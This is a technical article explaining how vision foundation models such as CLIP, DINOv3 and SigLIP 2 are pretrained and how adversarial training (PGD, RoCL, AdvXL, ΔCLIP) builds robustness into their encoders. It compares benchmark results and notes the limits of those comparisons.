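# Building Robustness into Vision Foundation Models during Pretraining

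## What vision foundation models are and how their robustness is measured

A vision foundation model is a large image model that a developer trains once on broad data and others reuse for many tasks. This initial training is called pretraining, and each later use is a downstream task. The model's core is an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar embeddings, so a small add-on can use them to determine, for example, the species of a bird or the distance to the car ahead.

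Robustness is the ability to keep giving right answers when the input changes in ways that should not matter. An encoder can fail in ordinary conditions, when fog or a cheap camera degrades the picture, or because somebody altered the picture on purpose.

Most current encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. It then runs the vectors through layers that update each one using all the others. The output is an embedding for every patch and, usually, one for the whole image. The whole-image embedding is enough for classification, but dense tasks, such as segmentation (labelling every pixel) and depth estimation, need the patch embeddings.

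### How developers pretrain an encoder

The oldest pretraining method is supervised learning, in which people label photographs and a network learns to predict the labels. ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, was the usual dataset. Labelling is slow, and a single label leaves out most of what a picture contains.

Captions are cheaper. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet and trained CLIP, OpenAI's pairing of an image encoder with a text encoder. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. The loss is low when each image is most similar to its own caption and each caption to its own image. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image i and $v_j$ for that of caption j, both scaled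 to length 1, and let $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$, where the temperature τ is a learned number that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches. Then

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image i, and the second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption i. A loss of this kind is called a contrastive loss. CLIP uses batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image is compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

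The text encoder also allows zero-shot classification, which requires no training on the task. A user embeds the class names and assigns each image to the class whose name embedding is closest to the image's embedding. Used this way, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, without using any of ImageNet's training images.

Self-supervised methods drop the captions too. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, in which two copies of the same network receive different crops, x and x′, of one image. Each copy turns its output into a probability distribution over K dimensions, and one copy (the student) learns to match the other (the teacher) by minimising $-\sum_k P_t(x)_k \log P_s(x')_k$. The teacher receives only large crops while the student also gets small ones,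 so the student has to infer the whole from a part. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1. The two networks could match by giving the same output for every image. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's output and sharpening the result.

Masked autoencoding trains a model to reconstruct missing parts of an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide 75% of an image's patches, encode the rest, and use a small decoder to predict the missing pixels. The loss is the squared error on the hidden patches alone. After pretraining, they discard the decoder and keep the encoder. The high masking rate matters because neighbouring patches are so similar that a model could fill in a few gaps without learning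 much about the scene.

These objectives do not include adversarial attacks. DINO trains a model to give similar outputs for crops, blurred copies and recoloured copies of an image, but the training code picks those changes at random and does not search for the ones that make the outputs differ most.

### The current families, and why they share weaknesses

DINOv3, from Meta, is the largest purely self-supervised model family in wide use. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained an encoder with 7 billion parameters and then distilled it by training smaller networks to reproduce its outputs. The training set held 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to the ultrasound benchmark *UltraBench 2* (2026). The stated aim of DINOv3 was a single encoder that serves many tasks at once while frozen, with its weights unchanged after pretraining.

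Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 is trained on captioned images (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, *SigLIP 2*, 2025). It learns to judge separately whether each image and caption match, whereas CLIP learns by comparing captions against one another. Training also includes a captioning task and, for the last fifth, DINO-style self-distillation and masked prediction. The model comes in four sizes, from 86 million to 1 billion parameters.

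The 2026 releases mix training recipes further. *TIPSv2* by Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), also from Google DeepMind, trains on the sum of a CLIP loss, a DINO loss and a masked-patch loss from the start. In NVIDIA's *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) instead train one student model to imitate SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and the segmentation model SAM3.

Many products therefore rely on the same few encoders. Google's open Gemma 3 models come in sizes of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports that all three use the same frozen SigLIP encoder, which has 417 million parameters. Only the language model gets larger. Ranzinger and colleagues note that Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses SigLIP 2, and that earlier RADIO models have been used in autonomous vehicles, robots and document readers.

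*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. If a small alteration to an image moves the embedding of a stop sign to where speed-limit signs lie, later components receive only the altered embedding. Public weights increase the risk, because an attacker can compute the alteration on their own copy of the encoder and then try it on any product that uses the same encoder. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes roughly similar attacks, in which researchers computed altered images on CLIP models and used them against other large vision-language models. Combined with repeated queries, these images often produced the responses the researchers had chosen.

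Vision foundation models can also be trained by distillation. Ranzinger and colleagues found that their teachers' embeddings carried fixed noise patterns unrelated to the image, and that a student copied the noise unless they changed the loss to prevent it. This suggests that a student can pick up its teachers' faults along with their skills, although this particular fault is not an adversarial one.

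Improvements could spread through the same channels. Tschannen and colleagues kept SigLIP's architecture in SigLIP 2 so that existing users could swap in the new weights, and users could adopt a more robust encoder the same way. This is much of the appeal of improving robustness during pretraining.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a number. The usual choice is a limit ε, the perturbation budget, on the size of the alteration δ, and there are several ways to measure size:

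- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value;
- the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes;
- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of robust fine-tuning, uses standard budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1, with brightness running from 0 to 1. These budgets allow very different changes. The ℓ1 budget lets an attacker switch 75 values from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 budget allows only four such switches, or a faint change spread across the picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values (three per pixel), and changing them all by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1 and an ℓ1 length of about 2,360, far above the other two budgets. Robust accuracy, the share of images a model still gets right under attack, is therefore hard to interpret without the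 norm and budget.

Why should changes this small do any harm? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only arithmetic. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each value by a weight and adding up. An attacker who raises every value that has a positive weight by ε, and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, shifts the score by ε times the mean absolute weight times the number of values. For the 224 by 224 image, with a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and a budget of 4/255, that is

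$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 2.4$$

No value has moved by more than 1.6% of the brightness range, but if the score is the log-odds of a two-way decision, a shift of 2.4 takes a model from 90% confidence in the right answer to about 46%. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the score mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.001, the noise typically shifts the score by about 0.006.

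This explanation is incomplete for deep networks because they are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity and found that networks are less linear along the direction of an attack than along a random one. The point about dimension still holds, because an attacker can make a very large number of small changes to an image that can all push the output the same way.

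### How attackers search

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute how the loss changes with each input value. A black-box attacker can only choose inputs and see the outputs. An attacker between these extremes may train or download a substitute model, attack it, and hope the attack transfers to the target. This can be close to a white-box attack when a private product uses a public encoder.

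The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here L is the loss, θ the model's weights, y the correct label and α the step size. Each step changes every value in the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then returns the image to the budget if the step took it outside. A single step of size ε is the older fast gradient sign method, which for a linear score is exactly the calculation above.

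PGD can fail to find adversarial examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around a few test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that gradient methods will not do much better. A model can also look robust because its gradients are a poor guide for the search. AutoAttack, a suite by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, is the common safeguard. It runs four white-box and black-box attacks, including a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically, and a model usually counts as robust on an image only if every attack fails. The resulting robust accuracy is still an upper bound, since a stronger attack could lower it. A guaranteed lower bound requires certified robustness, which rests on a mathematical proof.

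### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the learning process. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the allowed change to each image that increases the loss most, and the outer part finds weights that keep the loss low despite these changes. In pretraining without labels, L can be a contrastive or self-distillation loss.

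In one training step with a budget of 4/255 and ten rounds of PGD, the program draws a batch of images and holds the weights fixed. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, nudges each value by the step size, trims any total change beyond 4/255, and repeats this nine more times. It then feeds the altered images through the network with their original labels, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, and updates them. It discards the altered images because they were the worst case for the old weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* estimates that ten rounds multiply the compute needed for training by about ten, which is a large increase at the scale of SigLIP 2's 40 billion training examples.

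Training on random noise protects a network against adversarial attacks much less than adversarial training does. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a small network for handwritten digits and got an error rate of 89.4%. Training on randomly perturbed digits reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9% in a network of the same kind, even with their one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' best network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box ones.

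A popular variant, TRADES, separates being right from being steady:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'))$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the clean image x. The second measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the altered image x′ replaces x, and β sets the weight of this second term.

### Corruptions, distribution shift and effective robustness

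Most problems with images involve no attacker. Corruptions are degradations such as noise, blur, snow or heavy compression. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which applies 75 corruptions to ImageNet pictures. Distribution shift is a broader category in which the test images differ in kind from the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs, or scans from a hospital's new scanner.

Robustness of one kind does not guarantee robustness of another. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites earlier work in which robustness to synthetic corruptions only weakly predicted robustness to natural shift, though later work found a stronger link when the corruptions were varied enough. Robustness to shift and robustness to attack are even less closely linked. Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP much more robust to natural shift than supervised ImageNet models of equal accuracy, but its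 accuracy collapses under small white-box perturbations.

"Of equal accuracy" is the important phrase in that comparison. Better models tend to do better everywhere, so a high score on shifted images may show only that a model is good in general. Effective robustness removes this effect. Researchers plot many ordinary models by their accuracy on a standard test and on a shifted one, fit a trend line b, and ask how far a new model f lies above it:

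$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - b\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\right)$$

Results from Tschannen and colleagues show why this is worth doing. DFN, a CLIP-style encoder, and SigLIP 2 are comparable in size and have nearly the same zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, at 82.2% and 82.5%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in odd places, DFN gets 74.8% and SigLIP 2 gets 83.0%. DFN's developers chose its training data with a filter tuned on ImageNet, which may have raised its ImageNet score. This is also a reason to interpret ρ cautiously, since it depends on which test counts as standard and which models define the trend.

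### Adaptation, and what would count as built in

Most people adapt a pretrained encoder before using it. The lightest method is linear probing, which trains one linear output layer and leaves the encoder frozen. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The choice of method can substantially affect even clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images). For example, a masked autoencoder from He and colleagues reached 73.5% on ImageNet with linear probing and 84.9% with full fine-tuning.

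Parameter-efficient methods lie in between. The best known, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank-8 correction, this means training 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of detecting faked faces held up to a camera, uses LoRA to adapt encoders from the CLIP, DINO and SigLIP families.

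Any of these methods can run on ordinary or adversarial images. Adapting a pretrained model with adversarial training on the downstream data is called robust fine-tuning. It makes the encoder's contribution harder to determine, because the finished system's robustness may come mostly from the adaptation.

From here on, built-in robustness means robustness that is present before adaptation. It should show up when someone attacks the pretrained encoder through zero-shot classification or through a linear probe trained on clean images. It also cannot depend on a filter at the time of use, such as a network that cleans each image before it reaches the encoder. Filters may work well, but a developer who downloads only the encoder does not get the filter. The robustness must also remain after ordinary adaptation, when an attacker with the same budget attacks the whole adapted system. This last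 requirement is a matter of degree, because a linear probe leaves the encoder unchanged, while full fine-tuning on clean images can overwrite what the encoder learned in pretraining. The fair comparison is therefore with an ordinary encoder adapted in the same way. This definition excludes encoders that only make later robust fine-tuning more effective or reduce the compute it needs, though these are useful too.

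## The case for adversarial training throughout pretraining

The most direct way to build in robustness is to train the encoder on attacked images from the start of pretraining, or close to it. The main argument for doing so is that robustness takes a lot of data, and pretraining has far more of it than most downstream tasks. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, pointed out that large networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 classified 100% of the attacked training images correctly but only 45.8% of the attacked test images. The networks had in effect memorised how to resist attacks on the 50,000 training images. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had already suggested on theoretical grounds that robust classification needs far more data than ordinary classification.

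### The first adversarially pretrained networks

Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier on ImageNet, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels to match CIFAR, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They then adversarially trained it for five more epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

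ImageNet contains many of the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so the gain could have come from extra pictures of the same things. To check, they removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and repeated the pretraining with a smaller network. Robust accuracy fell by only about one point, so pictures of other subjects evidently helped almost as much.

They also froze the pretrained network and adversarially trained only its last layer. This gave 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than adversarially training a whole network on CIFAR alone. Since the frozen layers had learned only from ImageNet, some of their robustness must have carried over to the new images.

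All of this required labels. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) avoided them by training a network on puzzles made from the images, and attacked the network as it trained. The network had to predict how far an image had been rotated, how its shuffled pieces fitted together, or which patch belonged in a gap. The attacker changed pixels to make the network fail.

Chen and colleagues' results were much less favourable to adversarial pretraining. After adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network on CIFAR-10, the adversarially pretrained networks reached between 49.6% and 51.1% robust accuracy, depending on the puzzle. Networks with ordinary pretraining on the same puzzles reached between 50.4% and 51.0%. Both beat adversarial training from scratch, which reached 47.2%, and needed about half as many epochs. But adversarial pretraining added almost nothing over ordinary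 pretraining. When they instead froze the pretrained layers and trained the rest on clean images, robust accuracy was 18.2% for the rotation puzzle and under 7% for the other two.

One likely reason the two groups got such different results is that Chen and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 training images for both stages in their main experiments, so their pretraining added no new images. If a shortage of data limits robustness, adversarial pretraining should help least in this setting. Hendrycks and colleagues, who had reported that pretraining without attacks gave no substantial robustness, tuned for five epochs, which may also have been too few for an ordinary network to catch up. Chen and colleagues also tried larger sets of similar small images, and going from 30,000 to 150,000 raised final robust accuracy by about one point.

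### Attacking an image without a label

The puzzles were a stopgap. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) called such tasks ad hoc and moved to contrastive learning, which by then produced better ordinary encoders. Contrastive learning also suggests a more general attack. An attacker who has no label to make the model miss can still try to make the encoder give the altered image a different embedding from the original:

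$$\delta^\star = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \| f(x+\delta) - f(x) \|_2^2$$

Here f is the encoder. PGD can solve this approximately in the usual way, except that the attack has to start from a random point within the budget. At δ = 0 the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD cannot make progress. This approach is appealing because an attack that barely moves the embedding can hardly cause errors in an add-on that receives only the embedding, whatever the add-on's task.

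As with DINO, an encoder trained only to keep this distance small could give every image the same embedding, so the loss also has to keep different images apart. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) uses the other images in the batch to do this. Its method, RoCL, randomly crops, flips and recolours each image to make two variants, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It trains the encoder with a contrastive loss like CLIP's, in which $x_2$ replaces the right caption for $x_1$ and the other images replace the wrong captions.

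The attacker alters $x_1$ to raise this loss, which pushes its embedding away from that of $x_2$ and towards those of other pictures. The training step then treats the altered image as a third variant of the original, pulling all three embeddings together and pushing them away from those of the other images in the batch.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with ordinary contrastive learning had 91.3% clean accuracy and 0.6% robust accuracy. RoCL had 83.7% and 40.3%, and supervised adversarial training had 81.6% and 44.5%. The RoCL figures come from a linear probe trained on clean images, so the robustness came from the encoder. This is the built-in robustness defined in the previous section, which Chen and colleagues had found little of. When Kim and colleagues also trained the linear layer adversarially, RoCL's robust accuracy rose to 47.7%.

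Kim and colleagues also compared ways of measuring how far the attack moves the embedding. They report that attacking the contrastive loss worked best, but squared distance did nearly as well, with 40.1% robust accuracy and a clean accuracy almost five points higher. Cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two embeddings, gave just 9.3% robust accuracy on its own. So the simple attack in the formula above is good enough, but the choice of distance matters.

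These scores are less reliable than later ones because they were measured with PGD alone, not AutoAttack, though increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered the 40.3% score only to 39.7%. Under ℓ2 attacks, which RoCL had not trained against, a budget of 0.25 lowered accuracy by about 17 points, but doubling the budget lowered it by fewer than 3 more. Such a small further drop may mean that the attack missed stronger perturbations, so RoCL's apparent advantage over supervised training at the larger ℓ2 budget is somewhat doubtful.

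The robustness was also quite narrow. After transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, RoCL had 45.8% clean and 15.3% robust accuracy. This was better than the supervised transfer method Kim and colleagues compared it with, but an encoder trained on 50,000 tiny images is not a foundation model. Testing the idea on a foundation model required reducing its compute enough to make training on hundreds of millions of images practical.

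### How AdvXL made the attack affordable

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a recipe for adversarially training models with up to a billion parameters on more than a billion images. Earlier robust ImageNet models had at most about 200 million parameters and were mostly trained on ImageNet alone.

The saving comes from spending little on each image for most of the run. An attack of k steps requires k forward and backward passes to find the altered image and one more to update the weights, or k + 1 in all. The cost of a pass depends on the number of patches. A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 of them, and a 112 by 112 image into 49. The default AdvXL recipe has two stages:

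1. a long first stage on 112 by 112 images with a one-step attack, which means two passes over 49 patches;
2. a short second stage on 224 by 224 images with a three-step attack, which means four passes over 196 patches.

By this count, an image in the first stage takes about an eighth as much compute as one in the second. The default ImageNet run has 200 epochs of the first stage and 20 of the second.

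These shortcuts might not have worked, because a one-step attack is weak and small images lose detail. Wang and colleagues tested each one on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 87 million parameters, and measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD at 4/255. Training at full resolution throughout gave 54.5%, while shrinking the images in the first stage gave 52.5% with a quarter of the compute. Hiding three quarters of the patches instead, to save the same amount of compute, gave 46.5% when the hidden patches were chosen at random and 49.3% when one solid block was kept visible. Shrinking probably did better because a smaller image still shows the whole scene.

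The strength of the attack in the first stage had almost no effect on final robust accuracy, which was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% with one, two and three steps. Clean accuracy was highest with one step. In the second stage, going from one step to three raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

The first stage alone gave the model 39.3% robust accuracy, about three quarters of the final figure. Adding a short second stage on full-size images, with only a one-step attack, raised this to 50.6%. Most of the remaining gain therefore came from seeing full-size images, and less than two points came from the stronger attack. When Wang and colleagues used the same extra compute for a longer first stage instead, the result was much worse.

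Web images need a different training target because they have captions instead of class labels. AdvXL takes a text encoder from an existing CLIP-style model, freezes it, and trains the image encoder to match each picture with the embedding of its caption. The attack changes the pixels to disrupt this match. The text encoder adds little computation because it is frozen, and its size barely affected robust accuracy, which stayed between 62.2% and 62.3% across the three sizes tested.

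### What model size, data and training length each contributed

Wang and colleagues then varied the model size, the data and the training length. The table gives their results under 20-step PGD at 4/255, with compute in units of 10¹⁰ GFLOPs. All the models also trained on ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class version.

| Encoder | Added data | First-stage samples | Compute | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
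|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
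| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

On ImageNet-1K alone, going from the base model to the large one added 2.2 points of robust accuracy. Going from large to huge added only 0.2 points while using more than three times the compute. With ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 13 million images, going from large to huge added 2.2 points. A big model evidently needs more images before its size improves robustness, as the overfitting argument would predict.

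The second and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison of training data because they use the same model, number of training samples and compute. The images in the fourth row are more varied and repeat less often, which added 1.4 points. Training about three times as long on the larger set added another 2.2 points. Longer training on ImageNet-1K alone had brought diminishing gains.

The two web-scale rows are harder to interpret because the model, the dataset and the number of samples all change between them, and any of these could explain the six extra points. The large model trained on LAION-400M was 1.7 points more robust than the huge model trained on ImageNet-21K, with roughly equal compute. This suggests that, at that amount of compute, adding images improves robustness more than adding parameters.

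The ranking of architectures also changed with scale. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, beat the vision transformer by 1.7 points on ImageNet-1K and lost to it by 3.7 points on LAION-400M. Small experiments may therefore be a poor guide to which architecture to pretrain.

### The 71.0% result and the RobustBench record

The largest AdvXL model, ViT-g/14, has about a billion parameters. It was trained on 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 by 224 and a final 6.4 million at 336 by 336. Wang and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack on the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard for robust models, uses. At ε = 4/255, it reached 71.0% robust accuracy, compared with 59.6% for the previous best, a 197-million-parameter network called Swin-L. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 83.9% compared with 78.9%.

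The gain extended to attacks not used in training. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, robust accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model also trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. At an ℓ1 budget of 75, it was 46.7%, compared with 33.8%.

These last figures depend heavily on image size, because a fixed ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget is spread over more pixels in a larger image. The earlier record holder scored 47.0% on ℓ2 and 22.2% on ℓ1 at 224 by 224 pixels, and the 56.2% and 33.8% come from testing what appears to be the same model at 320 by 320. The comparison with AdvXL is close to fair in image size, since AdvXL's last training stage used 336 by 336, but its ℓ1 and ℓ2 scores are not comparable with scores from smaller images.

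The ViT-g/14 run used about 12 times the compute of Swin-L. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks from the start would have taken about 250 times as much. The huge model reached 69.8% with about 7.5 times the compute of Swin-L, so the last 1.2 points took about 60% more compute.

The 71.0% does not measure robustness on a new task, because the model was trained on ImageNet-1K and had already learned to resist attacks on that dataset's 1,000 classes.

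The RobustBench leaderboard is out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that its top ImageNet score in July 2026 was 62.12% at 4/255. This is well below AdvXL's 71.0%, so AdvXL is evidently not among the 30 models listed. None of the models on the leaderboard is newer than 2024, and 29 of the 30 ImageNet entries used no extra training data, so in practice it shows how much robustness people have achieved with ImageNet alone.

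Even the 62.12% on ImageNet could be too high, because a stronger attack might lower it. The score belongs to a version of Swin-L with a component from *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals. A CIFAR-10 model with the same component scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack broke more of the images, and RobustBench now gives the model's best known robust accuracy as 73.10%.

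Small differences between models can also come from the choice of test images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report 62.3% accuracy for Swin-L under AutoAttack, at the same budget, on a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. That is 2.7 points above its score on the 5,000 RobustBench images. AdvXL's lead of more than 11 points is too large to explain this way.

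### ΔCLIP and the zero-shot test

AdvXL left open whether a robust encoder could be as general as CLIP. A year later, *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), by the same lead author, took up the question. The team trained an image encoder called ΔCLIP adversarially on web images and tested it by zero-shot classification.

ΔCLIP uses the CLIP loss from the previous section, with an attacker inside it:

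$$\min_{\theta_I}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{CLIP}}\big(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_N+\delta_N;\; y_1,\dots,y_N\big)\right]$$

The $x_i$ are the images in a batch, the $y_i$ their captions and $\theta_I$ the weights of the image encoder. The attacker can raise the loss by making an image less similar to its own caption or more similar to another image's. Small changes in similarity can be enough. Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with one wrong caption, and the temperature is 0.01. The model then gives the right caption a probability of 99.3%. If the attack lowers the first similarity by 0.03 and raises the second by the same amount, the probability drops to 27%.

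The run had three stages:

| Stage | Image size | Attack steps | Budget | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

The first stage took roughly half of the compute, estimated as before by counting patches and passes. The last stage took about a fifth, though it had only 2% of the samples. Treating every sample as the last stage did would have taken around nine times as much compute in total. The actual training took about a week on a Google TPU v4-512 pod.

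"From scratch" applies only to the image encoder. Wang and colleagues first trained the text encoder on clean data, then froze it for the adversarial run, which was just as long. They used the DataComp-1B images and weighted the original web captions and model-written captions equally. They also added a captioning loss because it improved both clean and robust accuracy in early experiments.

They compared ΔCLIP with ordinary CLIP and with TeCoA and FARE, two methods that briefly fine-tune a pretrained CLIP encoder with adversarial training on ImageNet. The attacks combined two versions of PGD from AutoAttack, each with 100 steps, at a budget of 4/255. The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in per cent. The TeCoA and FARE results are for the versions tuned at the same budget.

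| Test | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 / 0 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 74.8 / 60.0 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 77.5 / 0 | 19.8 / 3.0 | 23.7 / 2.6 | 46.1 / 21.6 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7 / 0 | 39.6 / 13.1 | 43.9 / 9.7 | 63.3 / 42.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0 / 0 | 54.2 / 34.3 | 56.7 / 30.9 | 68.3 / 57.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4 / 0 | 37.8 / 8.5 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 91.7 / 88.0 |
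| FGVC (aircraft models) | 33.3 / 0 | 11.8 / 2.0 | 22.0 / 2.4 | 40.3 / 30.4 |
| Flowers | 78.2 / 0 | 38.4 / 12.4 | 58.0 / 12.2 | 77.0 / 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 / 0 | 78.4 / 29.7 | 76.3 / 27.2 | 95.1 / 68.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61.4 / 0 | 22.5 / 6.5 | 18.2 / 11.1 | 37.8 / 5.0 |

Despite its 400 million training pairs, ordinary CLIP scored zero on all 15 datasets in the study against a white-box attacker at this budget.

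The robust scores come from 1,000 images per dataset, so the standard error on ImageNet is about 1.5 points. ΔCLIP's 17.5-point lead over TeCoA there is far larger than that. But results on the other datasets are more informative about foundation models. TeCoA and FARE hold up fairly well on ImageNet, where they were tuned, but do badly on cars, flowers and aircraft. FARE classifies 63.8% of clean car photographs correctly, but only 12.7% of attacked ones. ΔCLIP drops only from 91.7% to 88.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two tuning methods overfit to ImageNet, which is another form of the overfitting problem from 2019.

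ΔCLIP's clear failure is on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes. It scores 5.0% under attack, when guessing would give about 10%, and 37.8% on clean images, against 61.4% for ordinary CLIP. A shortage of satellite images on the web cannot fully explain this, because OpenCLIP, an ordinary model trained on LAION-400M, scores 62.3%. Either the adversarial training or the particular data used for it seems to have made the model worse at classifying satellite images. Developers working with satellite images, or perhaps any images unlike ordinary photographs, should test such an encoder before relying on it.

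### How fair is the comparison with TeCoA and FARE?

The table compares finished models, and ΔCLIP differs from TeCoA and FARE in much more than the timing of its adversarial training. ΔCLIP is a ViT-H/14 that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, while TeCoA and FARE use the smaller ViT-L/14 at the standard image size. ΔCLIP also has different data, captions and text encoder, and uses the extra captioning loss. Its last training stage used a budget of 8/255, compared with 4/255 for the other two.

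Some of these differences are probably minor. In the AdvXL experiments, moving from the large to the huge model added 0.2 or 2.2 points, depending on the data. Testing an earlier network at 320 pixels instead of 224 added 1.7 points under ℓ∞ attack. Those were supervised ImageNet scores, so they are only a rough guide here, but size and resolution are unlikely to explain most of a 17.5-point gap.

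The perturbation budget used in training could matter more. In the same study by Wang and colleagues, FARE encoders tuned at 2/255 and 4/255 had 17.4% and 35.4% robust accuracy on ImageNet under attacks at 4/255. Nobody has shown whether tuning at 8/255 would raise robust accuracy further or mainly hurt clean accuracy.

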